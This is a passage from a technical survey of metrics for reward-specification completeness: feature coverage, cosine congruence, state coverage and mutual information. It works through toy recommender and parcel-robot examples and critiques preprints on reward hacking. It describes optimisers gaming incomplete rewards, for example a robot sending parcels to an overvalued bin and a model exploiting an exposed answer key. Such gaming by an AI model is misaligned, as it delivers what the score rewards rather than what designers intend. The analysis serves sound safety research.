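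The example does not meet the conditions of Theorem 2, which the paper uses to explain the fall. The model requires C to rise with every feature, but a square falls as a negative number rises towards zero. Moving diversity from 0 to −1 uses as much of the budget as moving it from 0 to 1, so the robot gains nothing by pushing it below zero. No feasible state has a utility below −20. The example shows that optimising an incomplete proxy can reduce utility, but not that the loss is unlimited.

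If features cannot fall below zero, the constraint meets the model's requirements. A robot that maximises the sum of J named features then divides the budget equally among them and sets the others to zero. Each named feature reaches 10/√J, so utility is J × 10/√J = 10√J.

| Features named | Feature coverage | Final utility | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 14.1 | 71% |
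| 3 | 75% | 17.3 | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

Here the count is informative, since each added feature helps and the loss can be calculated from J and L. This is partly because the features contribute equally to utility and draw on the budget in the same way, so it doesn't matter which ones the designers name. It is also because a neglected feature can't fall below zero, which limits the harm, and because the named features have the correct relative weights in the proxy. A proxy with three features weighted 10, 1 and 1 ends with a utility of 11.9, which is less than a proxy with two equally weighted features achieves.

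### Which features to name

Even in the symmetric example, the path to the final state also matters, because designers can stop the robot early. Suppose the recommender starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16. Rewarding either pair gives 50 percent coverage. If the designers reward revenue and engagement quality, and the robot shifts resources evenly, utility climbs to 20 when all four features reach 5 and then declines to 14.1. If they reward diversity and well-being instead, utility falls from the start and also ends at 14.1.

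Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the difference with a quantity they call sensitivity:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

This is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on the feature. In the recommender it equals 1/(2sᵢ), which is 0.5 for a feature at 1 and about 0.07 for a feature at 7. So a unit of resource adds about seven times as much utility when spent on revenue or engagement quality as on diversity or well-being, and this ratio shrinks as the levels even out.

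Their Theorem 3 gives a rule for choosing which features to name. It assumes that U and C are smooth, with U concave and C convex, and that the robot is "efficient", meaning roughly that it gives up an omitted feature only in exchange for something the proxy rewards. If the proxy names the J features with the highest sensitivities, and each of those sensitivities is strictly higher than all the others, then any gain in the proxy near the current state is also a gain in utility. Without the efficiency assumption, this guarantee fails. The robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a small gain in revenue, and the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

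The guarantee is local, so the designer has to revise the proxy as the world changes. Another result combines these revisions with a robot that holds every omitted feature constant. In each round the designer names the most sensitive feature and the least sensitive one, and the process converges to the best possible state. In the recommender, naming revenue and diversity first brings both to 5 and raises utility from 16 to 18. Naming engagement quality and well-being next raises it to 20. The result is optimal even though each proxy names only half the features. With more features, each proxy could cover a far smaller share, since the rule still names only two.

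Neither condition is easy to meet. Calculating a sensitivity requires knowing how much the designer values a small change in each feature, information about R* that a simple count doesn't require. To hold the omitted features constant, the robot must avoid affecting things nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard. Still, their results suggest that what happens to omitted features and how often the designer revises the proxy can matter more than how many features the proxy names.

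### Incompleteness as a variable in a theory of gaming

Wang and Huang's preprint *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (March 2026) gives the count a more ambitious role. The output of a task has N dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers K. The preprint defines incompleteness as

κ = (N − K)/N

which is one minus feature coverage. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, and more effort on a dimension improves its quality, with diminishing returns. The designer gives dimension i the weight wᵢ. The agent acts as if its weight were w̃ᵢ, a mixture of the designer's weight and the evaluation's weight rᵢ:

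w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers dimension i, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent rather than the designer's objective. The distortion index of a dimension is Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ/wᵢ. Dimensions outside the evaluation all have the lowest index, 1 − λ.

Proposition 1 of the preprint proves that when K is less than N, the agent's allocation of effort differs from the ideal one, its output is worth less, and it never puts more than the ideal effort into an uncovered dimension. Because this result compares a single evaluation with the ideal rather than comparing two evaluations, it does not show that distortion grows with κ, although Proposition 2 cites it for that claim.

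The missing claim is false in general. One counterexample that satisfies all the assumptions has three equally important dimensions, quality equal to the square root of effort, and λ equal to one half. The agent then gives each dimension effort in proportion to the square of its effective weight, w̃ᵢ². If the evaluation covers only the first dimension, with a weight of 1.2, the effective weights are (1.1, 0.5, 0.5) and total quality is 93 percent of the best possible. If the evaluation also covers the second dimension, with an excessive weight of 9, the effective weights become (1.1, 5, 0.5). Incompleteness falls from two thirds to one third, but total quality falls to 74 percent of the best possible.

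Incompleteness can also rise while distortion falls. With the same λ and an evaluation that covers only one of 100 equally important dimensions, again with a weight of 1.2, κ is 0.99 and total quality is over 99 percent of the best possible. This happens because the agent in this model always spends its whole budget and, apart from the evaluation, has the same objective as the designer. An evaluation that covers few dimensions therefore diverts little of the budget from where the designer would spend it. This is an odd way to model a system that learns what to do from its evaluation, and distortion might well grow with κ in a different model, but the preprint has not proved that it does in this one.

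The distortion index has a similar problem. Corollary 1(b) states that, when effort improves every dimension in the same way, the agent over-invests in any covered dimension with an index above 1. But in the example with effective weights (1.1, 5, 0.5), where the true weights are all 1, the first dimension has an index of 1.1 and receives only 1.1²/(1.1² + 5² + 0.5²), or about 5 percent, of the effort. The ideal is a third. The second dimension takes almost 95 percent. With effective weights (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), the first dimension has an index below 1 but receives 62 percent of the effort, which is more than the ideal third.

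The corollary fails because the dimensions share one effort budget, so each dimension's index has to be compared with the others. When every dimension gets some effort, the agent over-invests in those where Dᵢ exceeds a common threshold, which is the ratio of the marginal value of effort in the agent's problem to its marginal value in the ideal one. The threshold is about 2.97 in the first example and 0.66 in the second. The index therefore ranks the dimensions usefully, with too much effort going to those at the top and too little to those at the bottom, but finding the threshold requires solving for the agent's behaviour.

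### More tools, less coverage?

The preprint's most striking claim is that coverage tends to zero as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality (is the agent using it correctly?), and so does some fixed fraction α of the pairs of tools (is the output of one a suitable input for the other?). With T tools,

N ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2

If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², K/N approaches zero as T grows. For example, if α is 1 and evaluators can cover five dimensions per tool, they cover at most 50 of 55 dimensions for ten tools but only 500 of 5,050 for a hundred.

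The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on counting each pair of tools as one more dimension, equal to the rest. Suppose interactions between tools account for 5 percent of what the designer cares about, however many interactions there are, and evaluators check every tool separately. Coverage by count still goes to zero as tools are added, but the evaluation still covers 95 percent of what matters. And since distortion need not grow with κ, falling coverage would not by itself show that gaming gets worse. Wang and Huang propose, but leave to future work, a test that gives the same base model a larger set of tools and checks whether quality falls further on dimensions outside the evaluation.

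Wang and Huang argue that judging the whole task, including all its interactions, with a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so K = 1 however complex the evaluator is. This changes the meaning of K. In the distortion index, K is the number of quality dimensions that affect the reward, and one score can depend on all of them. If K is instead the number of outputs, a reward function identical to R* has K = 1 and an incompleteness of (N − 1)/N, which is close to 1 when N is large, even though it specifies the task perfectly.

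In the April preprint *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) describes a software library for inspecting reward models. It includes a "distortion index", which Nadaf credits to Wang and Huang but defines differently. The library tests how strongly a reward model separates the answers in pairs designed to probe particular dimensions of quality. The probes' scores, between 0 and 1, are combined into a coverage for each dimension, and the dimension's index is one minus the ratio of its coverage to the highest coverage of any dimension. A dimension that no probe measures gets the maximum value of 1, whereas it would get the minimum in Wang and Huang's index. The library's index is also purely relative, so if every dimension has the same poor coverage of 0.1, all of them score zero.

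Nadaf ran other parts of the library on two widely used reward models but lists validating this index as future work. Nadaf proposes training a reward model with one dimension deliberately missing from the evaluation, computing the index, training a language model against the reward, and checking whether the predicted dimension deteriorates. If it does, that would be evidence that this kind of coverage predicts gaming in a real system. The theoretical models cannot supply such evidence.

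### Splitting a feature changes the score

All these counts depend on how someone divides quality into features. The recommender's proxy names two of four features, a coverage of 50 percent. If an analyst splits community well-being into civility, safety and a sense of belonging, the same proxy names two of six, or 33 percent. If the analyst instead splits revenue into clicks, watch time and subscriptions, the proxy names four of six, or 67 percent. The recommender and its behaviour are the same in each case. For any specification that names at least one relevant feature and omits at least one, suitable splitting can produce any fraction between 0 and 1.

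Wang and Huang acknowledge that N is subjective and argue that their results hold for any N greater than K. That is true of results that need only K < N, such as the existence of some distortion, but the value of κ, which a metric has to supply, depends on the choice of N. A standard list of features for each kind of task would make scores comparable, but the scores would then partly reflect the choices of whoever wrote the list.

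### Weighting the features

The obvious fix is to weight each feature by its importance and report the share of total importance that the specification names. If a split feature's weight is divided among its parts, splitting no longer changes the score. Omitting a minor feature also lowers the score less than omitting an essential one.

This still leaves out the weights in the specification itself, so the earlier traffic reward with a thousandth of the proper weight on acceleration would keep its perfect score. Economists who study pay have a measure that uses both sets of weights. In their models an employee divides effort among several tasks. The vector d lists how much a unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer, and y lists how much it raises the performance measure that determines the employee's pay. Feltham and Xie (1994) call the measure congruent if it reflects the employee's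 contribution perfectly, which Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, states as the condition that d is a multiple of y. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk. His measure of congruence, as Thiele reports it, is the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors:

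cos θ = (d · y) / (|d| |y|)

The cosine is 1 when the measure weights everything in the right proportions and 0 when the two vectors are perpendicular. Omissions, wrong weights and irrelevant extra terms all lower the cosine. If commute time and acceleration matter equally, the traffic reward has a cosine of about 0.71, almost exactly the same as if it left acceleration out.

In the recommender model, the cosine is also the share of the maximum intended utility that the robot achieves, provided no weight is negative. The robot maximises y · s, and the squares of the features can sum to at most 100, so it chooses s = 10y/|y|. The intended utility is then 10(d · y)/|y| = 10|d| cos θ, and its maximum is 10|d|. The table applies this to a version in which revenue matters three times as much as each other feature, which makes the maximum 34.6.

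| Proxy | Features named | Importance named | Cosine | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | 1 of 4 | 50% | 0.87 | 30 |
| The other three, equally weighted | 3 of 4 | 50% | 0.50 | 17.3 |
| All four, equally weighted | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.87 | 30 |

The plain count ranks the revenue-only proxy last, although that proxy ties for the best result. Weighting the features by importance does not distinguish that proxy from the one that omits revenue, which does much worse. Only the cosine ranks the three proxies correctly.

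*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) interprets the angle θ in the standard model of pay. If the employee does not mind risk and the cost of effort is quadratic, equal across tasks and separate for each, then cos² θ is the share of the greatest possible surplus that the employer and employee can achieve. When L tasks matter equally and the measure counts J of them equally, cos² θ equals J/L, so feature coverage is exactly the right metric in this case. Counting half the tasks yields half the surplus, whereas naming half the features in the recommender yielded 71 percent of the utility.

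Budde's result also assumes that the employer sets the incentive at its optimal strength. When the measure is distorted, weaker incentives limit the damage. With two equally valuable tasks and a measure that counts only one of them, a pay rate three times the optimal rate makes the surplus negative. A system that simply maximises its reward has no incentive strength to adjust, so the squared cosine may be too optimistic for AI.

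### Where the angle fails

The result that matters is how closely the agent's actions match the ideal ones, which depends on costs as well as on d and y. Budde gives an example in which only the first of two tasks is valuable but the measure rewards both equally. The squared cosine is one half, but the true share of the surplus is three quarters. The tasks are complements, so effort on one makes the other easier, and even the ideal plan therefore includes some of the second task. Budde's generalised measure includes the costs and gives the correct figure.

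Differences in ability have a similar effect. Thiele's formulas let the cost of effort vary across tasks. We can apply them, ignoring risk, to two equally valuable tasks when the measure counts only one. If a given level of effort costs nine times as much on the uncounted task as on the counted one, the agent achieves 90 percent of the possible surplus. If the costs are reversed, it achieves 10 percent. Feature coverage and the squared cosine are one half in both cases. The same specification can therefore be nearly complete for one system and badly incomplete for another with different abilities.

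When measures are noisy and the employee dislikes risk, even a perfectly congruent measure may not be the best one. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, proved that, among measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, the congruent one is reliably the best only if all tasks are equally difficult and do not interact. This result probably matters less for AI, since it comes from the need to compensate a cautious employee for uncertain pay. *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* shows that enough informative measures together can induce undistorted effort, even if each one is distorted. For instance, measures with weights (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) each miss one of three tasks, but their sum weights all three equally.

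The angle also depends on how tasks are split. If two tasks are equally valuable and a measure counts only one of them, recording the counted task as two halves changes the vectors from (1, 1) and (1, 0) to (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and raises the squared cosine from one half to two thirds. But if the task's cost depends only on the total effort put into it, the agent still achieves half the surplus. The higher figure would be right only if the halves had separate costs, as two real tasks do. The right division into features therefore depends on the costs, and a designer who knows them can calculate the loss directly. Later work on distances between reward functions also uses angles, though between rewards rather than lists of tasks.

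The cosine also doesn't account for how far an omitted feature can fall. In the earlier example with 100 features, the specification that named 99 of them has a squared cosine of 0.99 but ended at −999, lower than the −985 for the specification that named only one feature and has a squared cosine of 0.01.

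## Does the share of reachable states that a specification gets right measure its completeness?

State coverage is the share of reachable states that a specification scores the same way as the intended objective R*. Unlike feature coverage, it reflects wrong weights as well as omissions, because a badly weighted reward gives wrong scores. But the share depends on how much each state counts, and the state weighting that best predicts regret depends on which states the system ends up visiting.

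A specification can be defined in a state without being correct there. For example, a test suite for a sorting program might run every line of the program but check only that the output has the right length. The suite would have 100 percent line coverage, a standard measure in software testing, but a program that returned its input unsorted would still pass. Reward functions are all defined in every state, so they can differ only in the share of states where they are correct.

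### One wrong state in a thousand

With weights w(s) that add up to 1, state coverage is

coverage = Σ w(s) · c(s)

where c(s) is 1 if the specification judges state s correctly and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a delivery robot can leave a parcel at any of 1,000 spots. Under R*, the recipient's desk is worth 10, 500 spots are worth 8, 498 are worth 2 and a rubbish bin is worth 0. The specified reward matches R* at 999 spots but gives the bin 11. If every spot counts equally, coverage is 99.9 percent. The robot chooses the spot with the highest specified reward, so it puts the parcel in the bin. Its regret is 10, the largest possible.

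Conversely, a reward that gives the desk 10 and every other spot −1 is correct at only one spot in a thousand but has zero regret.

| Weighting | What the designer needs | Coverage when the bin scores 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | A list of reachable states | 99.9% |
| Training data | A record of what the data contain | 100% if the data never include the bin |
| Visits of the optimised policy | The trained policy | 0% |

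The last weighting gives the most useful answer here, but it can miss errors too. Suppose the reward scores the bin correctly but gives the desk 0. The robot then chooses a spot worth 8. Coverage of the states it visits is 100 percent, but its regret is 2 because the error is in the score for the desk, where it never goes.

The fix is to include the visits of π*, an optimal policy under R*, as well as those of π_s, the policy that is optimal under the specified reward. If the specified reward is correct everywhere that either policy goes, then

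J*(π_s) = J_s(π_s) ≥ J_s(π*) = J*(π*)

where J_s is expected return under the specified reward, so regret is zero. If a share q_s of the first policy's discounted visits and a share q* of the second's have wrong scores, and no score is off by more than B, the same reasoning limits regret to (q_s + q*)B/(1 − γ). State coverage therefore does bound loss, provided the designer uses these two weightings and knows the size of the largest error. But a designer who has both policies and can evaluate them under R* could simply measure the regret.

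### What counts as a correct score

Requiring the specified reward to match R* exactly is too strict, because doubling every reward is harmless but would make almost every state count as wrong.

Even a reward with a smaller average error can rank answers less accurately. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on learning rewards from data, constructs a case with two kinds of prompt and two possible answers. The first answer is always better by 1/8, and both answers gain another 3/4 on the first kind of prompt. A reward that ignores this gain has an average squared error of 0.28 on the data, yet it always ranks the answers correctly. Another reward, which gives each answer its average score in the data, has an error of only 0.11 but always ranks them the wrong way round. This happens because the data mostly pair the second answer with the first kind of prompt,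 which makes that answer look better than it is.

Lee and colleagues avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average score before measuring the error. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more general correction, a distance called EPIC. It removes any potential-based shaping from two rewards, then computes their correlation ρ over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by differences in scale.

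This corrects the definition of error but does not solve the weighting problem. In the parcel example with uniform weights, the correlation between R* and the specified reward is 0.993, and the EPIC distance is only 0.06.

### When a low average error is enough

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that if a learned reward's expected error on the data is sufficiently low, the resulting policy is guaranteed to have low worst-case regret. However, they also proved that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. Similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, as is common with language models.

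The parcel example shows both results. If every spot has equal weight and the average absolute error is ε, the errors add up to 1,000ε. The robot's regret is at most the error at the spot it chooses plus the error at the desk, so it cannot exceed 1,000ε. The overvalued bin gives an average error of 0.011 and therefore a limit of 11, which is too high to be useful because regret cannot exceed 10. An average error of 0.001 would guarantee a regret of at most 1. A low enough average error therefore guarantees low regret, but the error required shrinks as the least-weighted state gets rarer.

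With the error level fixed, the average error is 11w, where w is the bin's weight in the data. We can make this average as small as we like by making the bin rarer, and the robot still chooses the bin.

Better data collection does not fully solve this. The robot would lose at least 8 at each of 499 spots, and under any data distribution at least one of those spots has a weight of 1/499 or less. An error there large enough to attract the robot raises the average error by only about 0.02.

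Gleave and colleagues prove a bound with a similar structure:

regret ≤ 16K‖R*‖₂ × (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ)

Here ‖R*‖₂ measures the size of the intended rewards, and K caps how many times more often either optimal policy makes a transition than the coverage distribution samples it. The bound is tightest when the distribution resembles the transitions those policies make. With uniform weights, K in the parcel example is at least 1,000, so the bound runs into the thousands. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering plausible transitions broadly and leaving out very unlikely ones, since this lowers K. That is sensible, but the designer has to judge what a trained system is likely to do. *STARC* (2023) adds that the bound is in absolute units of reward, and that EPIC gives no comparable bound on the loss relative to what the system could have achieved.

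### Coverage coefficients

Offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded data without trying anything itself, has a standard way to express how far a policy departs from the data. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define the concentrability coefficient of a data distribution μ as

C(μ) = max of d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a)

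where d^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at a given step. The maximum is over all policies under consideration, all steps and all pairs of state and action. A coefficient of 1 means that no policy does anything more often than the data do. In the parcel example it is 1,000 for uniform data, and infinite if the data never include the bin.

A weaker requirement compares the data only with an optimal policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a finding by Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) that if a coefficient of this kind is finite, an algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy from enough data. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the policy that collected the data.

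Covering the good policy is enough, even though the problem in the example comes from a bad one, because pessimism marks down policies that the data cover poorly. In the one-step setting that Lee and colleagues study, the penalty is γ_N√(C(π) − 1), where γ_N bounds the typical size of the error (and is unrelated to the discount factor) and C(π) is the average of one over the probability that the data contain the policy's choice.

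Suppose half the recorded deliveries go to the desk and the rest are spread evenly over the other 999 spots. The penalty is then about 0.25 for the desk and 11 for the bin, so the desk scores 9.75 and the bin roughly zero, and the robot chooses the desk. With uniform data, the penalty is the same for every spot and the robot still chooses the bin. Pessimism also requires a figure for the typical error, which must come from a source other than the specified reward.

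Lee and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for a robot that simply maximises the learned score. Its regret is at most 2γ_N√(C − 1), where C now covers every choice that some candidate reward would rank first. This limit is about 22 for the overvalued bin under uniform data, and the guarantee sets no limit if C is infinite.

Learning from comparisons needs a different coefficient, because a comparison reveals only a difference in reward. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives one, which *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) writes out for language models. For each candidate reward, it divides the average error in the reward gap between a target policy and a baseline policy by the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps between compared answers in the data. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. It is zero when the target and the baseline behave identically,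 because there is then no reward gap between them. It can also stay small for a policy that gives answers absent from the data, if every candidate reward ties the scores of those answers closely to the scores of answers in the data. Whether real reward models generalise that well has to be tested empirically.

For tasks with several steps, the preprint *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) bounds the contribution of reward error by √(HCV). H is the number of steps, C is a coverage coefficient for the policy, and V is the variance across the data of the error in a run's total reward. An error that adds the same amount to every run has zero variance, so it does no harm.

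### Regret that no learner can avoid

These are upper bounds, and a cleverer learner might do better. Lee and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, it cannot do much better. Suppose the coverage coefficient is at most C, the best available reward in a finite set of candidates F has an average squared error of ε, and the learner sees N noisy rewards, each between 0 and R_max. For any learner there is then some true reward, in a problem they construct, for which expected regret is at least

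(1/48) × (√(Cε) + R_max√(C log₂|F| / N))

where |F| is the number of candidates. More data shrink the second term but leave the first, which comes from the inability of any candidate to match the truth. If C is four times as large, the first term doubles.

In their construction, the learner chooses between two actions in many contexts, and only a fraction 1/C of the data includes the second action. In half the contexts, weighted by how often they occur, no candidate reward represents which action is better. The learner sees too few examples of the second action to work out which is better, so it has to guess.

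The result covers only one-step decisions, and it applies to the hardest case within a coverage budget, not to every problem with a given coefficient. In one of the problems the preprint constructs, always choosing the first action is optimal. The theorem also requires ε to be no more than R_max²/(32C), so the first term of the floor never exceeds 0.4 percent of the maximum reward. How regret grows with C and ε therefore matters more than the floor. The preprint discloses that AI tools helped with the proofs and that at least two authors checked every proof generated by a language model.

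The amplification by C also depends on measuring error as an average. In the construction, the largest single error is √(2Cε), about the same size as the first term without its factor of 1/48. A designer who could limit the error in every state would not have to multiply that limit by a coverage coefficient. This is a reason to measure completeness by the largest error rather than the share of correct states, though the largest error is much harder to find.

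### Reachability depends on the system

So far the set of reachable states has been fixed, but it depends on what the robot can do. Suppose the bin is behind a locked door. A robot that cannot open the door can reach 999 spots, and the reward is correct at all of them, so its coverage is 100 percent and its regret is zero. With the same specification, a robot that can open the door goes straight to the bin, so coverage on its visits is zero and its regret is 10.

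Capability can also mean searching harder among options that were always available. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a preprint that compares ways of optimising language models, Wahi (2026) points out that a typical model gives every allowed sequence of text a positive probability. Almost everything is then reachable in principle, so "reachable" has to mean reachable within some budget. One example is the n in best-of-n selection, where a model produces n candidates and a scorer picks the one it scores highest.

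To apply this to the parcel robot, suppose it draws n spots at random, with repeats allowed, and chooses the one with the highest specified reward.

| Spots drawn | State coverage on the robot's choices | Average intended value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 3.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.1 |

A little search helps the robot find the spots worth 8, but with more search it finds the bin. Uniform weighting describes a robot that does not optimise at all, so it becomes less accurate with each further draw.

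Greater capability doesn't always lower coverage. If the door also led to a spot worth 12, and the reward scored it correctly, the stronger robot would go there and coverage on its visits would be 100 percent. Wahi argues that a method that reaches further may run into larger scoring errors, but it may also move to states where the scorer is accurate. Losing access to a state can also expose errors. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent behaves well until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the worst option.

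Some quantities do move in only one direction. The best achievable specified score cannot fall as the set of available policies grows, as Wahi notes. Another is coverability, which Xie and colleagues define as the lowest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. They prove that it equals a sum over pairs of state and action, at the step where the sum is largest:

C_cov = max over steps of Σ (highest probability with which any available policy reaches the pair)

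Under this formula, adding policies never lowers the sum. A robot that can reach only 400 spots has a coverability of 400, and one that can reach all 1,000 has a coverability of 1,000. Even ideal data therefore cover a more capable system less well, or at best equally well.

Coverability also avoids a problem with simply counting states. If the robot's camera records the weather, the number of distinct states multiplies, but Xie and colleagues prove that adding details the agent cannot influence does not raise coverability.

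### Completeness and capability as separate variables

A formal model of specification gaming might treat completeness and capability as independent inputs, so that researchers can vary one, hold the other fixed and see how gaming changes. State coverage generally can't be used this way because it depends on the policies available to the system, as well as on the specification, R* and the environment, and a change in capability changes which policies are available. To hold coverage fixed while the robot learns to open doors, someone would usually have to correct the reward for the bin at the same time. The model would then describe a system that becomes more capable while its designers keep repairing the specification, rather than a more capable system with the old specification.

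The same difficulty can bias experiments. Researchers might train weak and strong systems on one reward, measure coverage over the states each system visits, and control for coverage when estimating the effect of capability. But some of that effect comes from stronger systems reaching states where the reward is wrong. Controlling for coverage removes this part and makes capability look less dangerous than it is.

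A designer could fix a reference set of states in advance and measure coverage on it, much as reward-model benchmarks report accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. Coverage would then not depend on a system's capability, but it would no longer describe the states that a particular system will reach. The designer could instead report coverage at several levels of capability, as in the table of draws. This keeps the connection with regret but gives a curve instead of a single score, and the part of the curve beyond the strongest system built so far would have to be forecast.

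New tools and permissions complicate the curve further. In Wahi's example, giving a language model access to a file system exposes an answer key. This changes the environment as well as the system, so Wahi recommends holding the environment and available actions fixed when comparing optimisation methods, and reporting any change to them as part of the intervention. A coverage figure should be reported with the same information, because tests that are adequate for a model may become useless once it can open the answer key.

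## Can completeness be measured in bits of information about the intended objective?

Mutual information, I(R*; R_s), is the number of bits by which knowing the specification R_s reduces uncertainty about the intended objective R*. As a completeness metric, it needs no list of features or weighting of states, and it sets a lower limit on how much a designer has to communicate. But it cannot show that a specification is faithful, because a reward can carry all the information about R* and still be the worst one to optimise.

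### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose a recipient wants a parcel left at one of eight spots, and the delivery robot considers all eight equally likely. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right spot, so the robot's uncertainty is three bits. The general measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x. Now suppose four of the spots are on each of two floors, and the specified reward gives a point for any spot on the right floor. Someone who sees this reward still has four candidates, or two bits of uncertainty. Mutual information is the difference:

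I(R*; R_s) = H(R*) − H(R*|R_s) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit

Here H(R*|R_s) is the average entropy that remains once the specification is known. Dividing the number of bits the specification provides by H(R*) gives a completeness score of one third. This works only if H(R*) is finite. If the intended weights could be any real numbers, H(R*) is infinite, and only the raw number of bits is available.

Strictly, mutual information describes a way of writing specifications rather than a single specification, because it averages over all the objectives the designer might have and the rewards they would write for each.

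### Bits as the length of a message

Suppose the designer sends a k-bit message, and R_s depends on R* only through that message. Then k ≥ I(R*; R_s), because a k-bit message has at most k bits of entropy and processing it cannot add information about R*. If the message length can vary with the objective, the average length can be slightly below I(R*; R_s). For 1,000 bits of mutual information, the average message is at least about 989 bits long.

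The message includes everything through which R* influences R_s, such as code, demonstrations and comparisons. As *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out, a comparison between two runs gives at most one bit. The answers to 50,000 comparisons therefore contain at most 50,000 bits, or about six kilobytes. A language model's pretraining text also carries information about what people want, so it would have to count as part of the message.

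### How many bits a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a March 2026 preprint, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use this limit to argue that a safe reward for a very capable system would require an impractically long message. In their model, rewards depend only on outcomes, and each outcome's true reward is between −1 and 1. The designer fixes R_s in advance, and the system then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected R_s.

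Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or R*. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is an uninformed reward, which also contains no information about either, but is optimised by a system that knows its environment perfectly. A superintelligent robot with a random reward would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They focus on cases where optimising the uninformed reward is much worse than following the uninformed policy. They set a safety threshold T between the two levels of performance and call any performance below it catastrophic.

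The other ingredient is attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments the system might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 states that if the system's expected true reward is at least T, then

I(R*; R_s) ≥ (1/p) × d(T, b)

d(T, b) = T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))

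The baseline term b is the average true reward from optimising the best uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that knowing what is attainable gives no information about R*.

The preprint's first proof covers a simple case, which a delivery robot can illustrate. The robot will go to one of a million buildings, but the designer must write the reward before learning which one. Each building has its own spots, of which 1 percent are safe (worth 1) and the rest are unsafe (worth 0).

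1. The robot goes to whichever spot in its building has the highest specified reward. If the reward is uninformed, that spot is safe 1 percent of the time.
2. Raising the figure to 50 percent in one building takes at least d(0.5, 0.01) = 2.33 bits about that building.
3. Rewards are independent, so bits about one building are no help in another. The designer has to supply 2.33 bits for each of the million buildings. Helping some buildings more than others doesn't lower the total, because d is convex.

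The total is 2.33 million bits. In this simple case, b is the average, 0.01, without the standard deviation. The robot can reach each spot only if it goes to that building, so the attainability of each spot is one in a million.

Attainability affects the total much more than the rarity of safe outcomes does. Making safe spots a hundred times rarer would raise d only from 2.33 to 5.64 bits, while having a hundred times as many buildings would make the total a hundred times larger.

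Conveying 2.33 million bits would take at least that many comparisons, which is a lot to collect, though the information itself would fill only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more. For a coding agent, they treat an outcome as the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable.

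These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, and those in terabytes seem doubtful. The factor d depends on how many bits it takes to single out some safe outcome, not on the length of its full description. For d to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of a trillion. That could be true of raw logs, because almost every possible string of characters is gibberish. But a short rule against gibberish would exclude almost all the bad outcomes at once, which cannot happen if rewards are independent.

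### When one verdict covers many outcomes

Theorem 2 relaxes the independence assumption by grouping outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, where a cell's attainability is the best chance of producing an outcome in it.

This can greatly lower the bound. Suppose every building has the same kinds of spot, such as desks, shelves and bins, and each kind has the same value everywhere. Each kind is then a cell the robot can reach in any building, so p = 1 and the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits.

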